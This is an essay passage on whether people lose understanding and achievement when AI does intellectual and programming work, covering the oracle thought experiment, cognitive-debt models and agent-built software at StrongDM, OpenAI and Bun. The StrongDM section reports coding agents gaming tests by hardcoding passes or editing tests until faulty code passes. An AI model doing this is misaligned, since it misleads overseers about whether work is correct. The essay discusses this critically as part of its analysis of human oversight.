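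The Catholic Church has a religious version of this idea. A 2025 Vatican document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, quotes Aristotle's line about the desire to know and treats the search for truth as part of what a person is. It warns that equating human intelligence with AI can lead people to value others only for the tasks they can perform. On this view, people are worth no less if a machine reasons better than they do. Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's defence of workers' rights during industrialisation.

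The argument so far applies to people as well as machines. If a colleague solves a problem before you do, you miss the achievement just as you would if Claude had solved it. But your colleague gains the achievement you missed, whereas when a machine solves the problem, there may be no person who gains it. If machines solve most problems, people may have fewer such achievements overall.

Some people care about more than this total. Suppose one mathematician in a remote village came to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and never told anyone. If her colleagues learned of it later, many would be glad that a human being had understood it, and not only for her sake. Danaher and Nyholm quote the philosopher Carissa Véliz on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. People had built the program, but she writes that its victory "did not feel like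 a win for humanity", unlike the first moon landing.

Almost none of the people who celebrated the moon landing had helped with it. They were proud because they identified with the people who had. That attachment is real and may be enough to justify keeping some humans at work on the great questions, much as people preserve a language that few of them speak. But it could also be a kind of team loyalty, and someone who doesn't share it isn't necessarily making a mistake. The argument from achievement doesn't depend on this attachment, because it concerns what is good for the person who understands.

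### What would be lost, and by whom

Some truths are not worth knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia's examples are the size of every grain of sand on a beach and the contents of a foreign phone book memorised by someone who can't use a telephone. If knowing these truths has no value, it seems wrong to say that knowledge is good in itself. Defenders who count knowledge as an achievement can reply that all achievements have some value as achievements, but a trivial one has so little that almost anything else outweighs it. They can also reply that achievements are good by nature even if a few are not good, just as pleasure is good by nature even if some pleasures are bad.

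Neither reply gives us a reason to find the phone book interesting. But the phone book is a weaker objection to the value of understanding than to the value of knowledge, because it contains almost nothing to understand. No entry explains another, so memorising it doesn't help a person answer any new what-if question. This also affects how we should count a machine's successes. If machines find a million new truths and people come to understand ten fewer important ideas, the gain does not obviously make up for the loss, because that depends on which truths they are.

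Another objection is that most people have never taken part in discovery. Few have ever proved a new theorem or worked out why sharks prosper in wartime, so if machines take over this work, most people lose no achievement of their own. Danaher and Nyholm make the related point that creative and supervisory jobs already belong largely to an elite.

This objection would be very strong if the good of knowing lay only in being first, but it is weaker if the good lies in understanding. A student who works out from Volterra's equations why fishing favours the prey has achieved something, even though Volterra worked it out a century earlier. Millions of people achieve this kind of understanding at school, and many more could. Students may miss out on it if they copy answers, as many of the Turkish students did, but not just because a machine made the original discovery.

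Machines could spread this good to more people. Aristotle says that mathematics began in Egypt because the priests there had leisure. Other people's work gave them that leisure, and machines might give it to everyone. A machine tutor that could explain any part of mathematics, as many times as needed, could also help people understand things they would never have reached alone. We don't know whether people would use their free time to learn, but the argument from achievement gives them a reason to, without giving them a reason to refuse a machine's help.

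The most serious objection is that grasping a machine's result is an achievement too. Rubinstein and Adriazola achieved something when they made the proof of the Riemann hypothesis more readable, even though AI helped them. On Bradford's account, anyone who understood 17 million lines would have achieved something enormous, since few things could be more difficult. If machines keep producing results that people find hard to follow, they will create opportunities for achievement faster than people can take them up.

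I think a defender of the argument has to accept this.

The third premise is only that a machine's having the answer does not *by itself* give anyone the good of understanding. People can still gain that understanding by studying the answer. They can't recover the experience of finding it first, which some mathematicians care about a great deal. The larger danger is that people won't study the answer at all, because they can use it without understanding it.

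### Achievement when a machine does the work

Danaher and Nyholm looked at how automation affects achievement in paid work. They think how great an achievement is depends on four things, none of them decisive alone: the value of the result, how far the person caused it other than by luck, how much effort, time and attention they put in, and whether they did it voluntarily. They argue that automation can reduce the first three even when people keep their jobs.

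How much it reduces them depends on the job people are left with. Some people maintain the machines, like the road crew that sets up a musician's equipment. Others follow a machine's instructions, like the Amazon warehouse worker who walks a route an algorithm planned. Both contribute to a valuable result, but Danaher and Nyholm think their part in it is worth less than designing or performing would have been. It reduces them least for people who direct machines, because they still decide what to make.

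A programmer who instructs a coding agent seems to belong in this fortunate group. But Danaher and Nyholm warn this group too. AlphaGo's designers built the program and supervised its training but did not work out its winning moves, some of which surprised them. So they could take credit for AlphaGo but hardly for a particular move. A programmer who asks for a working login page and accepts whatever the agent writes is in much the same position. Goedecke, who rejects most of what his agents produce because it does not fit his idea of the system, can claim more credit for the result.

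Critics have questioned how much follows from this. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes the weak claim that automation may open some gaps in achievement from the strong claim that it may reduce opportunities for achievement on balance. The warehouse and road crew examples support only the weak claim, because new work may offer achievements that the old work did not. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply by Daniel Tigard, accepts that automation threatens the value of work but objects that talk of "gaps" rests on ambiguities. Danaher and Nyholm do not count the achievements gained and lost, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

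They suggest four responses. Employers could emphasise other things that make work meaningful, such as skill, autonomy and good company, though this may not convince someone whose main task is stapling paper. People could add a human touch to what machines make, for example by carving patterns into factory furniture. They could take pride in what a team achieves, as long as their own part in it is essential. Or they could look for achievement outside work, in sport, art or hobbies.

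Understanding suits the last of these better than most achievements do. A carpenter whose employer buys a robot loses the customers who made the work worthwhile, but people can understand something without having a customer or even finding a new result. They could study number theory in the evenings for the same reason that they climb mountains that have a cable car. But many achievements also depend on other people's recognition and on a sense that the work matters.

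Lee Sedol felt this keenly and retired in 2019, saying that he could not be at the top even if he became the number one player. Other professionals kept playing and studied the machines' moves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They found that after programs stronger than any human appeared, players made markedly better decisions and tried more new moves. Some of the improvement may come from memorised openings, which a player can copy without knowing why they work. But a player who can explain such a move, and say when it would fail, has understood something about Go that Lee's generation did not know when he became champion.

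## An oracle that answers every question: what a society that relies on it would lose

Go players learned from machines partly because they could often work out why a surprising move was good. Heidari and Mohseni ask what people would lose if they couldn't work out the reasons, and imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains its answers. Scientists who ask for a vaccine against a new virus get one that works, and mathematicians who ask about an old conjecture get a proof that a computer can check. But people may never find out why the vaccine works or why the theorem is true.

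Heidari and Mohseni think people should use the oracle's answers. They also assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so they can't defend human research by pointing to AI's mistakes. If their argument works, it will still work when models improve.

The physicist David Deutsch (1996), in *The Theory of Everything*, imagined a weaker oracle, which predicts the result of any experiment. If engineers described a spaceship and a test flight, it could predict that the ship would explode on take-off. But it couldn't design a ship or work out how to prevent the explosion, so the engineers would still have to understand how the ship worked. An oracle that answers every question removes this reason to understand, because the engineers could ask it how to build a ship that doesn't explode.

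### Why people should understand

Heidari and Mohseni hold that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding of the world, in the service of human ends and values. The understanding is collective because no one person has to understand everything, as long as people do so between them and can check one another. It is durable if each generation passes on the ability to understand as well as an archive of results.

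Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three abilities. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim, including its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge and reject claims. Capability retention is a community's ability to keep doing the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system. People can often comprehend an AI's results, but Heidari and Mohseni expect heavy reliance on AI to erode critical assessment and capability retention more easily.

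They give three grounds for their principle. The intrinsic ground is that understanding is an achievement and good in itself. The instrumental ground is that people who understand something can foresee and correct failures, including those of the machines they rely on. The ground of self-determination is that a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and people can't contest what they don't understand.

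The history of scurvy illustrates the instrumental ground. In the 1790s the British navy began to issue lemon juice, which almost eliminated the disease, though nobody knew why. In the 1860s the navy switched to lime juice from the West Indies. Many doctors thought the acid prevented scurvy, but the limes contained much less vitamin C than the lemons. Steamships had shortened voyages, so for years few people noticed that the new juice was a poor remedy. An oracle could have warned the navy about limes if asked, but people who believed any acid would work would have had no reason to ask.

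A system that cared about sailors' health might have volunteered the warning. Heidari and Mohseni accept that the instrumental reason would be weaker if researchers solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want, and could verify that they had. For now, they argue, an AI that is more accurate than scientists might still fail in a new area or pursue other goals, so people need some way to check it that doesn't depend entirely on the AI. Even if the system were reliable and aligned, people would have some practical reason to keep their skills, in case they lost access to it.

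According to Heidari and Mohseni, the other two grounds would matter as much as before. This seems right for the intrinsic ground, since a machine's reliability doesn't give people understanding. It is less clear for self-determination. A town's residents can debate whether to add fluoride to their water, and vote against it, even if few of them know how fluoride protects teeth. They need to know the likely benefits and harms, which they can learn from testimony.

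Self-determination is therefore a stronger reason for people to control goals than for them to understand mechanisms. If AI became demonstrably reliable and aligned, the main reason for people to understand mechanisms would be that such understanding is good in itself, and other goods could outweigh that.

### A drug that nobody can explain

Heidari and Mohseni turn their principle into a test for when scientists may delegate a research task to AI. Under the part about human understanding, the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so. Under the part about human direction, accountable people must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

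Suppose an AI lists possible drugs for a bowel disease that patients, doctors and funders had already agreed deserved attention. A named researcher picked one of the drugs, can give reasons for the choice, and was free to reject it. The test allows this because people are still directing the research.

The researchers then randomly assign 1,000 patients to two groups of 500, giving one the drug and the other a placebo. After a year, 300 patients on the drug have no symptoms, compared with 200 on the placebo, but nobody knows why the drug works.

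Other scientists can defend the claim that the drug helps patients like these, because chance would hardly ever produce so large a difference. They can also contest it, for instance by asking how many patients dropped out. But nobody can yet defend the claim that the drug works by calming a certain immune cell. Heidari and Mohseni would call the finding verified but not understood. A finding is verified when people have used methods their community accepts to check that it is correct, and understood when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it.

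The label would matter to a doctor whose patient is pregnant or takes blood thinners if the trial included no such patients. Someone who knew how the drug worked could make an informed guess about the risk. Without that knowledge, researchers might need another trial for each new kind of patient.

The label would also carry over into later work. A chemist who modelled a second drug on the first would have to say that the argument depended on something nobody understood. Heidari and Mohseni want funders to treat explaining such findings as research in its own right. They would start with findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, those that many others depend on, and those that affect what people choose to pursue.

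The number of findings that a field's scientists understand could grow every year while the share they understand shrinks. If they understand 90 of their field's 100 findings, and AI adds 100 more of which they come to understand 10, the share drops from 90 to 50 per cent. Heidari and Mohseni treat the gap between what a field has found and what its scientists understand as one sign of how dependent the field is on AI, and leave each field to decide how large a gap it will accept.

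The same trial results could fail the test if the AI had also designed the trial and analysed and interpreted the data, while the researchers just signed the paper. The researchers might then be unable to defend even the claim that the drug works. Heidari and Mohseni care less about whether researchers used AI than about whether they can answer for the work without it. They recommend testing this in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers, where people can observe it. Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the wording of the two-part test, which she adopted with minor changes.

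### What if slower science costs lives?

The label doesn't delay the use of a drug that has already passed a trial, so patients could take it while researchers looked for an explanation. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium, which they use to treat bipolar disorder. For drugs that have passed a trial, this is a convincing reply to the possible objection that patients will die while scientists try to understand.

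But money spent on explaining a drug that works can't also pay for finding the next one. Heidari and Mohseni concede this and say their three grounds justify the cost, though they don't estimate it. A funder choosing between explaining one drug and testing another would need to know how often explanations prevent harm or lead to better drugs.

They also concede that in extreme cases scientists may skip the work of understanding and leave investigation and interpretation entirely to AI, while people still choose the goals. They allow this only if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide on it democratically, the researchers disclose what they did, and explaining the results takes priority afterwards.

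In a fast epidemic, a democratic decision might come too late unless legislators had agreed the terms in advance. It is also hard to say what makes stakes exceptional. Heart disease kills millions of people every year, so if saving many lives is enough to suspend the requirement, much of medicine might qualify.

### Experts, machines and groups

A patient who takes the drug already depends on chemists and statisticians whose work she can't follow, and it isn't obvious that depending on an oracle would be worse. Many philosophers hold that scientists must trust one another, not merely rely on one another, and that people can trust only those they can hold accountable. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that opaque AI systems create a problem for this view. Ortmann (2025) replies in *Of opaque oracles*, using AlphaFold as an example,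 that scientists can rely on an opaque system if trustworthy researchers have tested it properly and found it reliable.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge. They argue that scientists can question a human expert, whereas an AI's answer that no human understands leaves a gap in what the community understands. This shows that something is missing, but not that relying on the oracle would be unreasonable.

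Science has also survived researchers forgetting a good deal. Few of them compute by hand what their statistical software computes. Heidari and Mohseni agree that a community can withstand such losses, and they don't insist on traditional methods. But when researchers stopped doing these calculations, statisticians and programmers still understood them, and researchers still judged the results. AI can take over a task so that no one is left who understands it, and can also take over the checking that might reveal its mistakes.

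That is a good reply to the comparison with statistical software, but it concerns what AI can do, not what will happen. Neither the bowel drug nor the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has reduced anyone's understanding so far. Pharmacologists would begin to lose understanding if they stopped learning how to find out why drugs work.

Another way to close the gap would be to count AI systems as members of the scientific community, so that the community would understand whatever they did. Heidari and Mohseni answer that this would add nothing to human understanding, which follows from how they define their aim. They add that understanding serves human ends only when humans hold it. This goes too far, because an AI that understood the drug could serve human ends well by warning the doctor about her pregnant patient. Their better point is that nobody could judge whether the warning was right if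 no human understood the drug. They concede that if AI systems could answer for their claims as scientists do, it would be hard to deny them membership, and people would have to decide how to share direction with them.

In *Group Understanding* (2019), Boyd asks how a group could grasp why something is so if none of its members does. He calls this the problem of distributed grasping. Several friends can pull a man out of a river with a rope that none of them could hold alone, so a group can have a physical grip that no member has. Boyd thinks groups can grasp explanations in a similar way if their members rely on one another to reach a shared goal.

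In one of his examples, a garage employs specialists in engines, brakes and wheel alignment. A car makes an odd noise because of a combination of brake and alignment faults. The mechanics trust each other and share what they find, so together they can explain the noise. At another garage, equally skilled mechanics work separately and keep redoing each other's checks. The noise stops once they repair both faults, but they can't tell the owner what caused it.

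The reliance has to be mutual. Boyd says if one of the friends at the river is a bodybuilder who could pull the man out alone, and the others only pretend to help, the bodybuilder has a grip on the rope and the group does not. People who only ask an oracle questions are in much the same position as the friends who pretend, because they depend on the oracle but it can find the answer without them.

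The bowel drug is a harder case, because the AI proposed it and people ran the trial. This mixed group of AI and people might meet Boyd's condition for some questions about the drug. But the researchers don't understand even part of why the drug works, whereas each mechanic at the good garage understands part of the car. Heidari and Mohseni require the human members to hold the understanding between them, partly to avoid crediting a group with understanding something that none of its members understands at all.

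### Who chooses the questions?

An oracle that answers every question still leaves people to decide what to ask. Heidari and Mohseni grant that an AI that understood human values perfectly might choose questions better than funding agencies do, but they follow the philosopher Philip Kitcher in thinking that people settle which questions matter through deliberation. Even an AI that could predict an election with certainty could not replace it, because the winner's authority comes from people having voted.

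This argument is persuasive for choices such as whether to spend more on childhood diseases or on dementia, where it matters who decides. It is less persuasive for ranking a thousand candidate compounds, where people mostly want the ranking to be right. Heidari and Mohseni would let people delegate many routine choices, as long as people set the standards, can give reasons for what they adopt and keep real authority to refuse. They also admit that scientists and funders now choose most questions with little input from the people affected, and welcome AI that gathers those people's preferences.

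Formal authority may mean little if people can't judge what they are approving. Nobody can see whether a researcher chose a hypothesis or just accepted the one the AI ranked first. That is why Heidari and Mohseni ask for a named person who can defend the choice. To defend it well, that person has to understand a fair amount about the alternatives.

### A model of growing dependence

People could keep all these abilities while using an oracle, but they might not bother. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliable answers weaken the incentive to understand, and that when many people respond to this, a community becomes less able to give reasons for what it believes. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, turns a similar worry into an economic model. It follows four quantities for each person:

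| Symbol | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| k | Skill: the ability to reason and check work without AI |
| b | Cognitive debt: the accumulated work done with AI that the person couldn't reproduce, check or correct alone |
| a | The share of demanding steps that the person hands to AI |
| x | Deliberate practice without AI |

People choose a and x in each period, and their choices change k and b:

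```
next k = (1 − δ)k + ℓ(1 − a) + νx
next b = (1 + r)b + d(a) − ρx
```

Skill fades at rate δ. People build it up through the steps they still do themselves, ℓ(1 − a), and through practice, νx. Debt compounds at rate r because gaps in someone's knowledge make it harder to learn more and to notice errors. Handing work to AI adds d(a) to the debt, and practice reduces it by ρx.

Suppose a profession has 100 units of skill and 10 of debt. At Meng's illustrative rates, skill fades by 4 per cent and debt grows by 10 per cent each period, which we can take to be a year. If nobody learned, practised or took on new debt for ten years, skill would fall to about 66 and debt would rise to about 26. The ratio of debt to skill, which Meng calls leverage, would rise from 0.1 to 0.39.

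While AI works well, nobody notices the debt. It reduces output only when AI is unavailable or can't solve a problem. People judge the risk of failure by how often they have seen one. If they start by expecting failures in 30 per cent of years, and lower their estimate by a tenth after each quiet year, then after ten quiet years they will expect them in only about 10 per cent. So they hand over more work, which adds to their debt and gives them fewer chances to learn. In the model, higher leverage makes a crisis more likely, so the real risk rises while people think it is falling. The economist Hyman Minsky described a similar pattern in finance, where long calm periods encourage people to borrow too much.

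A crisis may not correct this, because if people have to meet the same targets with less skill, they may use even more AI to fix AI's mistakes. Meng therefore proposes a tax on AI use that rises with leverage, and regular tests of what people can do without AI.

Several of the model's assumptions are close to its conclusion. In the equations, people gain skill only by working unaided or by practising, so the model assumes the loss view rather than deriving it. Meng puts AI tutoring and feedback in a separate category, as uses that hand nothing over to the machine. The model also assumes that debt grows faster than skill fades, that people can't see leverage, and that more leverage makes crises more likely. The proof that leverage keeps rising leaves out practice, although elsewhere in the model people choose how much to practise.

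The published graphs add little support. They use a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that people give next year 95 per cent of the weight they give this year, and they let debt grow by 10 per cent. Elsewhere the paper requires the discount factor multiplied by the growth factor to be less than 1, but in the graphs 0.95 times 1.10 is 1.045. Meng has no data on whether cognitive debt grows in this way, and calls the size of the effect an open question.

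The model also assumes that AI gets worse as people rely on it more, but so far the opposite has happened. Dropping this assumption would strengthen the main result, because people hand over more work to better AI. An oracle that never made mistakes would prevent many of the crises in the model, but people would still suffer from having lost their skills if it became unavailable.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which AI can erode general knowledge because it is accurate. A doctor who works through a difficult case helps the patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. If AI gives her the diagnosis, the patient still benefits, but she may add nothing to that knowledge. In the model, general knowledge can eventually vanish if AI is accurate enough and people respond by making much less effort.

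Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that the model assumes AI doesn't add to general knowledge itself. An AI that could do what Heidari and Mohseni suppose would add a great deal, though people might not understand what it added. Kallel and El Louadi also note that nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort when AI improves. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites. Programmers may have been reasoning less, or doing the same reasoning in private chats where others couldn't learn from it.

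A summary from MIT describes a drastic remedy, a moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Under the cap, some patients would get worse advice now so that doctors kept learning. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better ways of pooling what people know always help in their model, and Kallel and El Louadi prefer this approach. The doctor could use the AI's diagnosis and still publish what she learned from the case, provided she had worked through enough of it to learn something.

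## Software teams that neither write nor read their code

Some programmers already treat code much as Heidari and Mohseni's scientists would treat the oracle's vaccine, testing whether it works without studying how. In July 2025 Justin McCarthy, the co-founder of StrongDM, and two colleagues formed a team that would write no code by hand. StrongDM's software controls which employees can use which computer systems. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team has two rules, that humans must not write code and that they must not review it.

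McCarthy traces the idea to a version of Claude released in October 2024. He writes that with earlier models, mistakes piled up during long programming jobs until the program collapsed, but with this one, programs became more correct as the agents kept working on them.

### Judging a program by what it does

The agents did not get far until the team added tests, small programs that run part of a larger one and check the result. They then began to cheat. Suppose the only test asks whether Ana, who works in finance, may open the budget. This function passes:

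```
def may_open(person, document):
    return True
```

It would also let in someone the company dismissed yesterday. Agents that can edit the tests can cheat in another way, by changing a test until the faulty code passes.

The team therefore wrote scenarios, which are stories in which a user does something from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code. In one scenario, Ana might move from finance to sales, lose access to the budget and gain access to the customer list. McCarthy compares scenarios to the examples that researchers hold back from training so that they can test a model on something it has not seen. Agents write the program from a specification, a description of what it should do, and revise the program until it does well on the scenarios.

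Trying all this on real services would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the team had agents build working copies of six of them, including Slack and the login service Okta. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, describes a visit in October 2025, when simulated employees were already asking for access to simulated systems. As he understood it, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it build a copy. The copy had to work with the ready-made code that programmers use to connect to the real service. The team could then run thousands of scenarios an hour.

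The software often contained language models, so the same scenario could turn out differently each time. The team therefore used a measure it called satisfaction instead of pass or fail. Satisfaction is the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user, as judged by a language model. If agents run 50 scenarios 20 times each and the model approves 980 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 98 per cent. The score is the same whether the 20 failures are annoyances scattered across scenarios or every run of the one scenario in which a dismissed employee should lose access. For security software, the second case is far worse.

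People who work like this can know well what the program is for and how it behaves in the situations they thought to describe. They may also know its architecture, if they wrote the specification themselves. The team evidently regards the code as replaceable, since it released its own coding agent, Attractor, as three documents with no code and told users to have their agents write the program.

Willison was impressed, but said security software was the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed code. He also balked at McCarthy's advice to spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, or about $20,000 a month. Hiding the scenarios makes cheating harder, but it doesn't help with a situation nobody described, or with a mistake the judging model shares with the model that wrote the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises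 the legal objection that the method upends how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not ready for it.

The team's later history doesn't settle these doubts. The best evidence for its method would be a record of how the unread code has held up, and the later developments don't provide one. In March 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026) reported that Delinea, another security company, had bought StrongDM. McCarthy now runs a company called Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings", according to his conference profile on Sched. On what appears to be its website, Diffusion proposes to build them with the client's own employees, who already understand their company's permissions, exceptions and controls. Delinea offers a product with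 the security-key maker Yubico that requires a verified person to approve what an AI software factory releases. That makes someone responsible for the release, but they can approve it without understanding it.

### A million lines at OpenAI

A team at OpenAI started with an empty project in late August 2025 and let only Codex, its coding agent, write the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that five months later the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside the company. Three engineers, later seven, had directed about 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a program. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built a handwritten version to compare.

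In an interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that for the first six weeks the work went ten times slower than if he had done it himself. When Codex failed, the engineers asked what it lacked, such as a tool, an instruction or a smaller task, and had Codex build the missing piece instead of taking over themselves. Lopopolo calls this harness engineering. The harness is the set of tools, instructions and checks that surround an agent.

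Much of the harness was documentation. One long manual did not work because it distracted Codex from the task and soon went out of date. The team replaced it with about 100 lines that pointed to other documents, including designs, plans with a record of decisions, a list of known shortcuts and quality grades for each part of the software. Another document covered who was on the team, who the customers were and what the team hoped to achieve in the next year. Codex could not use anything that people had only agreed in a chat or kept in their heads, so the team had to write it down.

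For example, the program once failed because it could wait forever for a network reply. To fix this, Lopopolo had Codex add a time limit to the code, and a rule to the reliability document that every network request must have one. Agents that write or review code could then apply the rule everywhere.

Programs enforced some of the rules. The team divided each area of the product into six layers, from data definitions to the user interface, and allowed code to depend on other layers in only one direction. If Codex broke this rule, an automatic check rejected the change and returned instructions for fixing it.

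Human review shrank as the work sped up. The engineers paid close attention to the code early on, but according to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), changes began to arrive faster than they could review them when the third engineer joined. By February 2026 human review was optional, and agents did nearly all the reviewing. By April most human review happened after a change had been merged. Lopopolo sampled the changes to see where the agents were struggling, as he might if he led 500 engineers. People still decided when to prepare a release, and someone had to approve a basic trial of the app before it shipped.

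The team had to supervise the reviewing agents too. At first, the agent that wrote a change acted on every review comment, and some changes never settled. The team then let it postpone or reject comments and told the reviewers to lean towards approval, which presumably made reviews less strict as well as faster.

Lopopolo reports other problems. Codex copied patterns it found in the code, including bad ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". The team later wrote down its principles and had agents look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute. Lopopolo also told Latent Space that he had "lost track very often" of the state of the code. A colleague once had an agent replace the component Codex used to operate the app, and Lopopolo kept working without noticing. The team now meets for 45 minutes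 every day, largely to share what has changed.

These engineers seem to understand the product's purpose and the rules of its architecture well, but only parts of the code itself. The replaced component could support either view. Lopopolo did not know how an important tool worked, but he also didn't need to, since the new one did the job. He needed to know more when the structure had to change. He said he spent the most time steering Codex when it was doing the hardest reorganisations of the code or turning a new idea into a first working version.

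Lopopolo does not always regret what people fail to learn. When early users complained that the app was slow, an engineer had Codex build a tool to display a recording of what the program had been doing. Lopopolo later decided that this had wasted an afternoon, since Codex could have read the recording and found the answer in about five minutes. He is right if the only aim was to fix the fault. But people may also want to understand something themselves, as Willison and Litt did when they had their agents build animations and games, and the engineer may have learned from the display why the app was slow.

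Böckeler (2026), who works at the consultancy Thoughtworks, objects in *Harness Engineering* that Lopopolo's post covers the quality of the code but not how the team verified that the product did what it should. Her objection is a little too strong, because Lopopolo describes agents that record a video of a fault, fix it and record a second video to show that it has gone. But he gives no figures for the faults that users ran into. Böckeler also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code, and that the team gained trust in the code by restricting what the agents could build. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the method works elsewhere without similar investment, and says that nobody yet knows whether a program built this way will stay coherent for years.

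The team has since moved further from the code. In January 2026 a new model raised its output to between five and ten pull requests per engineer per day, and Lopopolo found it exhausting to keep switching between agents. So the team built Symphony, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* explains that Symphony gives every open task its own agent and restarts agents that stall, while engineers review the output. If a person rejects a change, Symphony discards all of it and an agent starts again.

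By June the team was completing 70 pull requests per engineer per week. Tessl gives a starting rate of 3.5 a week, which would make this a twentyfold increase, but Lopopolo's own post gives 3.5 a day, which makes it fourfold, assuming a five-day week. New engineers made the team faster within two weeks instead of slowing it down for months, because Codex already worked by the team's rules. This is good evidence that newcomers could get work done, but it doesn't show how much of the program they understood.

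### A translation with the original at hand

In August 2026 the programmer Paul Dix described another case in *The end of programming*, which Willison (2026) quotes in part. AI had translated a large program into a new language, and the result was running on millions of computers. Dix argued that AI can keep refining a very complex program until it works, as long as people build a way to verify it and direct the AI properly. He made this argument to reject the objection that the translation was easy because the old program served as an "oracle", meaning a standard that the new one had to match.

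Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that he wrote the first version in a year, without AI, in the language Zig. It had memory-handling errors, many of which another language, Rust, catches before a program runs. In May 2026 he had up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translate more than 535,000 lines into Rust. The translation took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. They might have needed longer, because people usually keep adding features to the old program during a rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month rewrite can end up taking more than two years.

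This case was easier because the old program settled what the new one should do. For example, the Rust version crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes, and nobody had to debate the right behaviour because the Zig version had ignored the extra byte. Bun also had some 60,000 tests, which make over a million separate checks and work whichever language Bun is written in. Sumner accepted the translation only after it had passed every test.

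It still contained at least 19 new faults, all since fixed. One came from a pair of lines that, in simplified form, look almost the same:

```
Zig:   assert(insert(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert(file) == expected)
```

Both lines insert a file in a list and check the result. But Rust leaves the whole second line, including the insertion, out of the version that users receive, so a feature that depended on the list broke for some users. The line worked in the version that programmers use for testing. To spot the fault by reading, a person would have to know this rule and notice that the line also inserted the file.

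Sumner's team understood much of its code even though agents had translated it from Zig to Rust. He had the agents keep the original structure so that people who knew the Zig code would recognise the Rust code, and he read a lot of the two versions side by side. In Naur's terms, the people who had the program's theory were still on the team, and most of that theory still applied.

Dix is right that verification took skill. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern, and he tried three files before attempting all 1,448. Two other copies of Claude, instructed to look for errors, reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it. But the tests and the original code came from years of earlier work on Bun, and a team with a new product has neither. StrongDM could compare its copies of Slack and Okta with the real services, but it had no such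 standard for the permission software it was building.

### Learning from the agents' surroundings

A supporter of the relief view could say that these engineers have found a new way to understand their software. Writing the rule about layers requires working out how the parts of the program should fit together, and writing a scenario about a dismissed employee requires deciding what happens to that employee's documents. These decisions are part of what Naur meant by a theory. Agents' failures can also teach people by exposing unstated assumptions, such as the assumption that every network request would have a time limit.

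However, much of what the engineers wrote down was knowledge they already had. Lopopolo describes the harness as a way to get his colleagues' ideas of good work out of their heads. He had previously led work on the productivity of 350 engineers, and Sumner had written Bun. Putting such knowledge into words may well sharpen it, but it is less clear that someone who lacked it could acquire it this way. People also don't learn how a particular part works from general rules, and they learn little from a fault that one agent finds and another repairs.

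Agents can also take over the design of the surroundings. To produce Symphony's specification, the team had one agent describe the existing code, a second build the system from the description alone, and a third compare the two versions and correct the description. They repeated this until agents could reliably reproduce the system from the description. Lopopolo finds it easier to start with code produced by agents, discuss it with his team and then extract the specification. People's understanding then depends on the discussion.

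Neither McCarthy nor Lopopolo reports testing what the engineers understood. It would not be hard to ask the engineers what would happen if some part of the product changed, or to plant an error in it and see whether they find it. Testing engineers who have only worked through agents would be the most informative.

### Debt that nobody notices

McCarthy, Lopopolo and Sumner all had reasons to present their projects as successes. Programmers with worse experiences have also written about them. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 such sources, mostly blog posts and articles by practitioners. It uses "cognitive debt" roughly as Storey, one of the researchers, does.

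The practitioners explain that a team may not notice the debt while the program works, passes its tests and gives users their features. The gap in understanding shows only when someone has to change the code or deal with a failure. Neat code from an agent can also look like code that somebody has understood. Team members used to learn about each other's work by reviewing it, but reviews become shallower when agents produce more code than people can read closely. Some teams then blame messy code for problems that come from not understanding it, as Storey's students did.

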